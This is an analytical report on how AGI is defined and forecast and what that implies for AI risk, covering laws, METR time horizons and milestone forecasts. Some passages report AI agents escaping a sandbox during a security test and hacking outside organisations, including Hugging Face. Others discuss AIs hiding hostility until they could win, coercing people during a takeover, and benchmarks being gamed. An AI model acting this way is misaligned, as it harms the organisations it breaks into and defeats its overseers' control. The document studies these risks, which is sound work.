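A period without a disaster is stronger evidence against a risk argument if the argument implies that disaster is likely to come soon. Suppose someone is 50% confident in an argument that implies a 10% chance of disaster in each year after AGI arrives, and thinks there is no risk if the argument is wrong. Even if the argument is right, there is a 73% chance of three years without a disaster, so three such years should lower the person's confidence to about 42%. If AGI arrived with Astra, the three months since then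 without a disaster should lower it only to about 49%. But if the argument implied a 90% chance of disaster within a year, one year without a disaster would lower confidence in it from 50% to about 9%.

Karnofsky suggests that hostile AIs might behave well until they could win. That possibility makes years without trouble even weaker evidence of safety, but they still count for something. Anyone who becomes more worried when an AI misbehaves has to become at least slightly less worried when AIs had the chance to misbehave and didn't.

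### "AGI is here, so takeover is near"

The opposite inference needs all the usual linking premises about AI research, power, motives and defence, and the claims that AGI has arrived include hardly any of them. Chen and colleagues are the clearest example, because they define intelligence so that an oracle with no goals can have it. A reader who treats their conclusion as the first step towards a takeover has to add the autonomy that they deliberately left out.

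Whether people think AGI has arrived is also a poor guide to how worried they are. Cowen thought it had arrived and expected it to be "not much of a social event". Cotra thinks it hadn't arrived by January 2026, but considers it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could keep themselves running and growing if every human died. She guesses that many people who say we already have AGI would find that forecast absolutely crazy.

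Some facts reported alongside the announcements are better evidence for the linking premises than the announcements are. Siegler quotes a report that earlier models played a significant part in supervising Astra's training, a first for a model OpenAI has released. He thinks that if this kind of work accelerates, it will arguably matter far more than a declaration of AGI. That seems right, though supervising a training run is much less than designing the next model alone.

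On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for extreme caution. He argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. His argument doesn't depend on whether Astra is AGI, because it is about what developers can't yet control. It is a reason to slow down, but it doesn't show that a takeover is close.

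Anil Seth, a neuroscientist quoted by Live Science, warns about the feeling that we have reached a turning point. An exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from anywhere on it, so people could have the same feeling in 2026 and in 2036.

### What arrival does tell us

The arrival of AGI in the research sense does bear on risk, for example as evidence of how fast AI is improving. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had to excuse simple arithmetic errors by their candidates for AGI. Three years later, Astra solved nearly all of a set of problems meant for research mathematicians. AI may have improved unusually fast at mathematics because answers are easy to check, but anyone who had expected this progress to take thirty years should probably expect other advances sooner too.

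Generality also changes what developers have to test. Deep Blue could only play chess, so nobody needed to check whether it could hack into a hospital's computers. A general model can do tasks its designers never thought of, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasise, so developers can't list everything it can do from its intended uses. They may learn that it is good at something dangerous only by testing for it or from news reports.

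In the same essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give a reason to doubt that superintelligent abilities could suddenly emerge. On a test of five-digit sums, small models get every answer wrong and larger ones abruptly get most of them right. But a test with easier sums and partial credit shows steady improvement as models get larger.

This works better for abilities than for their effects. Suppose a model has to get ten steps right to break into a network. If its success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of getting in rises from 11% to 60%. Good metrics would show the gradual improvement, which is a strong reason to use them, but the effect on the network's owner depends on whether the model completes all ten steps.

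We have also learned something about control. A billion people use ChatGPT, according to Brockman, and it mostly does what they ask. This is evidence against the idea that any general system would immediately pursue goals of its own. It is weaker evidence about agents that work for days without supervision, which companies increasingly want to sell.

### Break-ins by models that might not be AGI

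In July 2026, Anthropic revealed that Claude had broken out of a locked-down environment during a security test and hacked several outside organisations. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face earlier that month. Live Science reports that Elon Musk pointed to incidents like these as signs of the singularity.

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, thinks they were signs of incompetence. He told Live Science that the attack on Hugging Face showed OpenAI hadn't isolated its agents properly, and that engineers routinely isolate software. He describes the hacking as tedious and says it reached no confidential data. Marcus argues that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the attack if they had been switched on.

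This is a good answer to Musk, since a break-in that any competent network engineer could have prevented is poor evidence of a superintelligence. It is much less reassuring to people worried about control. If Crowcroft is right, the companies building the most capable models can't be relied on to isolate them properly, and a model doesn't need to be brilliant to get out of a poorly isolated system. Better isolation would have stopped these particular attacks, but it would not have changed the behaviour of agents that broke into someone else's computers when they got the chance.

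The incidents also make it harder to say that nothing bad has happened since AGI arrived, although the damage was tiny compared with Carlsmith's trillion dollars. They happened while people still disagreed about whether AGI existed. Chen and colleagues had said in February that the leading models qualified, Marcus said that they didn't, and Brockman didn't welcome the AGI era until weeks after the incidents. The intrusion into Hugging Face's servers happened regardless of who was right. If a company had been saving its strictest safeguards for the arrival of AGI, it would have had to establish before July that AGI had arrived for those safeguards to help.

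## Proposals to split or drop the term

Several researchers think the arguments over whether AGI has arrived are a good reason to drop the term, or at least to use it more carefully. Their proposals differ partly because they blame it for different problems.

### Naming the change

In a 2026 post, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. Like the Bay Area in Irving's comparison, the term gave a useful direction from far away, but Toner thinks today's best systems already meet some definitions of AGI and fall well short of others. When two people discuss AGI, one may be thinking of OpenAI's o3 with some tools and the other of AI that could run civilisation without humans.

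People often use the word to predict that the world will change dramatically once AI reaches some point. Toner would have them name that point and explain why it matters. She suggests:

- fully automated AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion;
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses;
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and could therefore do without us;
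- AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration, which should change how we treat it.

This list usefully separates each milestone from its supposed consequence. For example, someone can expect fully automated AI research by 2032 and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow.

People also use "AGI" to say that AI still has a long way to go. In those cases, Toner suggests saying "AI that's far more capable than what we have today", or simply "superintelligence". She admits that "superintelligence" is fuzzy too, but thinks it is far enough from existing AI to indicate a direction. Because dry definitions bore people, she also recommends vivid predictions, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year.

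The computer scientist Julian Togelius wants people to drop the word because he thinks nobody can define it usefully, even though he has written a book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. Togelius (2025), in *Stop talking about AGI, it's lazy and misleading*, gives the best definition he can think of: a system that can do about 90% of economically important non-physical tasks, with little instruction, as well and as cheaply as an average professional. He then argues that this fails too, because the important tasks keep changing:

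- If the list changes with the economy, we have reached AGI several times already. Copying manuscripts was once skilled work for monks, for example, until the printing press took it over.
- If the list is the one from January 2025, "AGI" will mean something else next year.
- If the list includes every task that will ever become important, we would have to wait decades to find out whether a system qualified.

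The second option is better than Togelius suggests. Economists can keep stating prices in 2025 dollars in later years, and the Forecasting Research Institute similarly judges AGI by 2025 standards. Togelius's own definition would work well enough for a forecast if he kept the list fixed.

His better point is that "AGI by 2035" suggests a single event, with one set of rules before it and another afterwards. That may be right, but it needs an argument, and people who use the word can assume it without giving one. He also thinks people should replace "AGI" with a more precise term whenever they use it in an argument.

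### Dropping the goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are more worried about what researchers try to build than about how people read forecasts. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus:** a shared word makes people think that they share a goal.
- **Bad science:** vague concepts make claims harder to test.
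- **Presumed neutrality:** researchers present choices about values as purely technical.
- **Goal lottery:** money or luck determines which goals people pursue, whatever their merits.
- **Generality debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Exclusion:** experts in other fields and the people whom AI affects get little say.

Generality debt is the most interesting of these because "general" sounds like the most technical part of "AGI". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model can do and whether its performance surprises people. They also cite the argument that engineers can't test a product under standard operating conditions if its makers say it works in any environment.

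They propose that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more people in choosing them. They doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough, though they credit the "Levels of AGI" framework with avoiding some of the traps. In their view, people want AGI as a goal largely because it offers the whole field a single vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also expect the words "intelligence" and "general" to encourage hype however carefully they are defined.

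This is a reasonable case against organising a whole field around AGI. But for researchers who want a single goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings, which is at least as vague as AGI. Changing the goal also wouldn't remove the need for forecasts. A company with no interest in AGI might still build a dangerous system while pursuing a specific goal, such as software that finds security flaws.

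### A procedure for judging claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* keeps the word "AGI" but provides a way to examine claims that it has arrived. In outline, someone who wants to judge such a claim would:

1. Decide what the definition is for. The paper's own criteria are for public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived, which might trigger a regulation or a clause in a contract.
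2. Work out what the definition counts, such as success at tasks, the replacement of workers or the speed of learning.
3. Rate the definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria, giving reasons.
4. Record who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who decides whether a system qualifies, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rules.
5. Apply the definition to the claim, and see whether the verdict depends on a choice that nobody has stated.

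The table shows the paper's ratings for four published definitions and a common informal one. It gives no total, because a total would hide the reasons for disagreement.

| Definition | Can people test it? | Does it require breadth? | Is it clear about autonomy? | Is the comparison clear? | Is it stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
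| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Chollet | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The paper then applies the procedure to the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, it finds that only the informal definition could support the claim, and only if people accept the speaker's choice of tasks. The claim fails under the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues. *Levels of AGI* classed the systems as only "Emerging", and the claim can't be judged under the charter's definition without evidence about jobs.

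Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with a well-educated adult, but they require it to match that person across the whole range of mental abilities, whereas the claim counts only the tasks at which AI does better. The procedure is useful here because it shows that the speaker uses the comparison without the demanding test that goes with it.

However, one person chose the definitions, rated them and ran the trial. According to the paper, nobody has checked whether other people would give the same ratings. The criteria also don't cover danger, so a definition could get five high ratings and still apply to a harmless system. According to the paper, a definition meant to trigger safety measures should tolerate some false alarms, but one meant for public verdicts should not. Someone worried about takeover would therefore have to change the criteria as well as the definition.

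### What laws use instead

Laws can regulate advanced AI without deciding whether any of it is AGI. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26. It defines catastrophic risk partly by whether a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act also uses both computing power and harm as criteria.

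The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines "artificial superintelligence" but attaches its main duties to computing power. To count as a superintelligence, an AI must meet three conditions:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks.
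- It could potentially change its own functions in ways that might get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

This definition makes risk part of the meaning of "superintelligence", so a brilliant but harmless machine doesn't qualify. Nobody then has to show that superintelligence would be risky, but it becomes harder to show that anyone will build one.

The bill would require the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a government testing programme and hand over its code, training data and model weights on request. The minimum fine for refusing would be $1 million a day. The term "superintelligence" mainly affects what the programme would study, as officials would assess whether AI systems could reach it and draw up options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation. A court could therefore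 impose the fine without deciding what superintelligence is, whereas a prison sentence under the Sanders and Casar bill could depend on that decision.

Computing power is easy to measure before anyone knows what a model can do, but it is a poor measure of danger. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations to train today could take only 10^25 in about two years, far below the threshold. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

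Specific legal wording can also be too broad. The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario", read literally, covers any case in which an AI system behaves contrary to its instructions, such as a chatbot writing 200 words when someone asks for 100.

The US defence authorisation act for 2026, by contrast, uses "artificial general intelligence" without defining it, although it defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and to report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The act became law in December 2025, whereas the Hawley-Blumenthal bill was still a proposal when AGORA collected its text in February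 2026.

An earlier bill proposing a very similar committee did define AGI. *S. 2604*, which Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2025, described it as AI with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". This definition is very close to one of the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's three conditions for superintelligence.

Lawfare says people commonly understand AGI as AI that could automate most jobs that require human thinking. A member of the Pentagon committee might instead think of a system that could win a war. Leaving AGI undefined does less harm here than in a law with penalties, because the committee only has to study the subject and make plans. But if the committee forecasts when a rival country will achieve AGI, Congress will need to know which meaning it chose.

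### Replacing the word in the argument

Togelius's advice is easy to try on the argument that AGI will probably exist by 2035 and could destroy humanity. With the economic sense in the first line and the strategic sense in the second, it becomes:

1. Software that can do most paid work at least as well as people will probably exist by 2035.
2. A system that can pursue its goals against human opposition and win could destroy humanity.
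3. So by 2035 AI could probably destroy humanity.

The conclusion no longer seems to follow. The missing premise is that if such software exists by 2035, a system that can defeat human opposition will probably exist by then too.

Even if both that premise and the first line are probable, the conclusion may not be, because their probabilities have to be multiplied.

Another way to repair the argument is to use one definition throughout. If both lines concern software that can do most paid work, the second line becomes the claim that such software could destroy humanity. Karnofsky tries to show something like this with his argument about hundreds of millions of AI copies. If both lines concern a system that can defeat human opposition, the first line becomes a forecast of that system, and forecasts about paid work provide little support for it.

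The same test applies to the sceptics' argument that AGI is here and nothing terrible happened. Replacing "AGI" with a description of the AI in question shows that they are treating the harmless arrival of AI that can discuss almost any topic as evidence about AI that can overpower humanity.

Replacing "AGI" doesn't remove every ambiguity from arguments about AI risk. The phrase "could destroy humanity" might mean that a system would be able to do it, or that there is a serious chance that it would. Even an argument with clear definitions of AI can switch between these two meanings.

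### What new terms cost

The meanings of new terms can drift as well. Karnofsky and Ben Mann mean different things by "transformative AI", and Sarma and colleagues treated a forecast of it as a forecast of AGI. "Superintelligence" has drifted further, as Trump's order shows. A reader of Toner's post doubted that the word would stay useful, because misleading definitions were already appearing.

Coining a new term doesn't necessarily get rid of the old one either. Toner thinks "AGI" had stopped being useful by 2022, when ChatGPT was already general in a way that earlier AI was not. Instead of dropping the term, people started talking about "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which she jokes is "obviously a totally different thing". A full description is harder to misuse than a new name, but people will shorten it because it is too long for most headlines.

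Precise wording can also hide a disagreement about facts. Two researchers who both forecast fully automated AI research in 2032 seem to agree, even if one expects AI capable of takeover within months of that date and the other doesn't expect it for another fifty years. If one forecasts an automated coder by 2029 and the other forecasts machines that can do every task by 2060, they may conclude that they are only forecasting different milestones, even though each would think the other's date absurd. Researchers can find such disagreements by forecasting both milestones and the time between them.

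A shared word can help people act together before they agree on the details. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* accepts that a definition meant for coordination can be vaguer than one meant for verdicts. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also allow that strong agreement on one goal may sometimes be crucial, as in collective action on the climate. Preventing an AI catastrophe could be similar. Governments that waited for a perfect definition before discussing the danger might start too late. But a treaty that limited "AGI" without defining it would be very hard to enforce.

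This is the best argument for keeping "AGI" as a rough direction. Even Legg, who suggested the name, agrees that AGI is very hard to define, and according to Togelius, Legg treats it as something like a spectrum or an aspiration. Toner also sees a use for vagueness. She likes the phrase "AGI-pilled" because it describes someone who thinks that AI will soon become extremely good and that this is a huge deal, without implying that they have a particular system in mind.

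A rough direction is enough for a student choosing a career or a government deciding whether to hire AI experts, but not for a forecast with a date.

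## Forecasting dangerous capabilities instead of an AGI date

Someone who wants a warning with a date can forecast when AI will gain a specific dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, instead of when AGI will arrive. A good milestone is relevant to a particular argument for catastrophe, and people can observe it while they still have time to act. Its wording also ensures that an AI can't meet it without having the ability the forecaster had in mind. Assembling a model car would be a poor milestone because it has almost nothing to do with any argument for catastrophe, even though it is easy to observe and hard to fake.

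### AI that could survive without people

In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone for people who want to know whether AI could take over the world. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines a "completely self-sufficient AI population" as a set of AI systems, with the chips, factories, power supply and robots they need, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

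This would take a very wide range of abilities. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to maintain the power grid and their data centres. They could run more copies of themselves by writing more efficient code, but eventually they would have to mine pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build more data centres. Later they would need new sources of energy and materials, and protection from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

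AIs could have all these abilities and still not be self-sufficient, for example if people still maintained the power stations. Cotra likes this feature of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a much longer delay will give a later date, so this real disagreement will show up in the forecasts.

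Self-sufficiency matters to arguments about extinction because AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would soon stop working too. An AI that wants to keep existing therefore has a reason to wait. But AI could still cause our extinction earlier, because a reckless AI might not care about surviving or might misjudge how much it needed people, and a terrorist who used AI to design a virus might not care whether the AI kept working.

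AIs could take over without being self-sufficient. They might deceive or threaten people into doing essential physical work for them, just as human conquerors have often depended on the labour of the people they ruled. Cotra therefore warns against waiting for a self-sufficient population of AIs before putting safeguards in place.

Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. People should see much of it coming, since robot-run mines and chip factories are hard to hide. But nobody can test the milestone by removing all the people, and she expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and it isn't clear how replaceable the remaining workers are. That period could easily come after Kokotajlo's point of no return. In the meantime, she suggests asking how an AI that tried to take over this year would make itself less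 dependent on people, and then looking for signs that one is trying.

### The AI Futures Project's ladder

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has mostly given up the word "AGI" in its forecasts. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI Futures Model*, define a series of milestones instead:

- **Automated coder:** AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for this work.
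- **Superhuman AI researcher:** AI that can do all of the company's AI research. It matches the best human researcher at choosing experiments and learning from them.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** AI that is ahead of the company's best human researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median researcher.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI that equals or beats the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work.
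- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In chess, if the median professional had a rating of 2,500 and the best player 2,850, an AI would need 3,550 to be superintelligent by this standard, because its lead over the best player must be twice the best player's lead over the median professional. Few other kinds of work have a rating scale, so it will be much harder to tell whether an AI has a large enough lead in diplomacy, for example.

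The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought two of these milestones had a 50% chance of arriving. The dates come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The April dates for TED-AI are approximate because the update says only that they moved about a year and a half earlier.

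| Forecaster | Milestone | Around January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo | TED-AI | December 2030 | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| Lifland | TED-AI | January 2035 | About mid-2033 |

A precise definition doesn't make a forecast stable, since these dates moved by more than a year in about three months. Part of the change came from AI improving at coding faster than the two men expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the level of ability he thought the milestone required. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he decided that an automated coder would have to manage, with 80% reliability, a task that takes a person one year rather than three.

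Kokotajlo and Lifland also disagree by two years about when the automated coder will arrive, although they use the same definition and built the model together. According to a note from the AI Futures Project, their biggest difference outside the model is intuition. Progress in coding agents makes 2027 or 2028 feel right to Kokotajlo, while Lifland feels it will take longer.

The gap between the automated coder and TED-AI is about one year in Kokotajlo's April dates and about three in Lifland's. The difference between two medians is only a rough guide to how long someone expects the step to take. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence, which is further than TED-AI, in less than a year, and a 60% chance of doing so in less than three. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say that their model's translation from skill at AI research to general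 ability is very rough, so the forecasts for later milestones are more speculative than those for earlier ones.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the dates slightly earlier again. It also added a simple way to forecast the automated coder, based on "uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. The forecast assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

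(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

This gives a date of about May 2028. If the uplift in August was really 1.2, the top of the range that METR found in one study, the same calculation gives about 33 months, or May 2029. Methods based on AI companies' revenue and on METR's measurements of coding ability gave similar dates to the full uplift model. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the same few people chose the inputs for all of these methods. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

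All these August forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. They would therefore not be wrong if a government slowed AI down, but planners have to allow for that possibility separately.

The automated coder milestone is useful evidence about whether AI research will speed itself up. It is hard to observe, because no company is likely to have to choose between its engineers and its AI, so outsiders would have to trust what the company said it would choose. A company could also meet the definition while people with the job title "researcher" still write the difficult code, because it might prefer AI to its engineers for the huge amount of routine code AI writes. None of the milestones, including superintelligence, covers what the AI wants or who is defending against it.

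### METR's time horizon

Many of these forecasts rely on a measure called the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

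Suppose an AI completes 80% of tasks that take people 15 minutes, 50% of tasks that take an hour and 20% of tasks that take four hours. Its 50% time horizon is one hour, and its 80% time horizon is 15 minutes. Time horizons measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so the AI itself might finish a one-hour task in ten minutes.

An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in any given job. METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. The people METR times are new to the project, like freelancers who have just been hired, so they take longer than an employee who already knows it. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

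In May 2026, METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its test tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of the 228 tasks took people at least eight hours. If an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR can tell that its horizon is longer than those tasks, but not how much longer.

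The estimates were already uncertain for weaker models. With an earlier, smaller set of tasks, METR (2026) had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Analytic choices also affect the estimates more when few tasks are hard enough to challenge the model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

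An AI could also get a longer horizon without becoming much more capable in general. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, METR had only 14 tasks of that length and had published their topics. A company could train a model on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the six-year trend, and similar trends in other data, didn't depend on those few tasks. That reply is a good defence of the trend, but a weaker defence of any single model's score.

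Kokotajlo worried in December 2025 that METR would have practically given up by 2027, because people have to spend so long on each new task. So far it hasn't, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update for METR published on 20 November 2026, uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

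METR also tested models on work that requires more judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are a good reason not to treat a one-week horizon as evidence that AI can run a research programme. They are less reassuring about hacking, because an AI can usually tell whether it has broken into a computer.

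*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, uses data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in messy, real research. The length of tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If Naam is right, the automated coder could arrive later than forecasts based on time horizons suggest. His figures have the big advantage of coming from real work, but they also depend on which tasks employees choose to give to AI.

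### How milestone forecasts have turned out

People can check a forecast of AI's time horizon within months, without the decades of waiting that a forecast of AGI by 2050 may require. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

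The panel also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The medians were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from its May value, it would reach eight hours in five or six months. The experts must have either expected the trend to slow sharply or not extrapolated it.

Other milestone forecasts have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of 2025 about a year in advance.

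| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

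These forecasts are impressive for such a fast-moving field. But the largest underestimate on a test was for cybersecurity, the ability in the table that matters most for a takeover or a cyberattack. The forecasters also mostly expected rapid progress, and half thought HLMI would exist by 2030. Those who expected it by then were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a good record on one-year milestones doesn't yet show whose AGI date to believe.

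Milestones can still expose a bad long-term forecast early. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction, but says it would have been better to include intermediate predictions too. If Anthropic had named abilities that AI should have by mid-2026, people could have judged the prediction well before the deadline.

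### Thresholds that developers set and measure

AI companies also use milestones to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework rated risk in several areas on four levels, from low to critical. A model reached the high level for biological and similar weapons if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave meaningfully better help with creating a known threat to someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course. This threshold fits the misuse argument well because it specifies who is using the model as well as what the model can do.

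Reporting on each dangerous capability separately shows differences that a single announcement about AGI would hide. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the company's critical level for cybersecurity. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. It considers that its models have reached the lower level, but in June it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher one.

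The weakness is that a company has to judge its own product, using phrases such as "meaningfully better" that are open to interpretation. Some people in the 2025 survey therefore expected OpenAI to avoid reporting higher risk. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons from medium to high, but it did. OpenAI also raised its levels for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously. These changes are decent evidence that companies don't always hide bad news. But the survey's question about persuasion couldn't be resolved, because OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025.

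Outside checks help, but so far the company decides what the public sees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff and to unreleased models' results. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI use probably accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that AI made them up to 12 times faster.

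Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up. That might be true, and publishing ways to accelerate AI could do harm, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Sarma and colleagues think AI companies are best placed to measure how much AI speeds up their research, but may not want to share the results unless their competitors do too. They suggest agreeing on common measurements and funding independent testing outside the companies.

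METR's finding surprised some specialists. According to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The post also quotes Cotra as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. A company can continue as before if it disagrees with an outsider's reading of its threshold.

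Even when a company accepts that a model has reached a threshold, it may not do what outsiders expected. OpenAI released Astra in the same month that it announced the model had reached the critical level, though it responded to the threshold by limiting access to the model's full cyber abilities. Someone who correctly predicted when a model would reach the critical level, but assumed that no company would release such a model, would still have been wrong about what OpenAI did.

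Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which events should make governments reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Neither event looks far off. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, then early in 2027 AI would succeed at least half the time on tidy tasks, like METR's, that take people two working weeks. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research in August, according to the company's own index.

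### Dangers that no milestone covers

People can only set milestones for dangers they have thought of. A time horizon measures one AI system on one task, for example, so it wouldn't have revealed what hundreds of agents could do together to Hugging Face. Adding a test for cooperation now would be sensible, but it may not detect the next danger that nobody anticipated.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to forecast this way because it doesn't depend on AI gaining any particular ability. Companies and governments could hand over decisions one at a time to systems that had passed every test for hacking and weapons. Someone worried about this would do better to track how much of a country's income still goes to human workers, or how many important decisions people still make themselves. These figures are better evidence of who has power than benchmark scores are, but much of the handover may already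 have happened by the time they clearly change.
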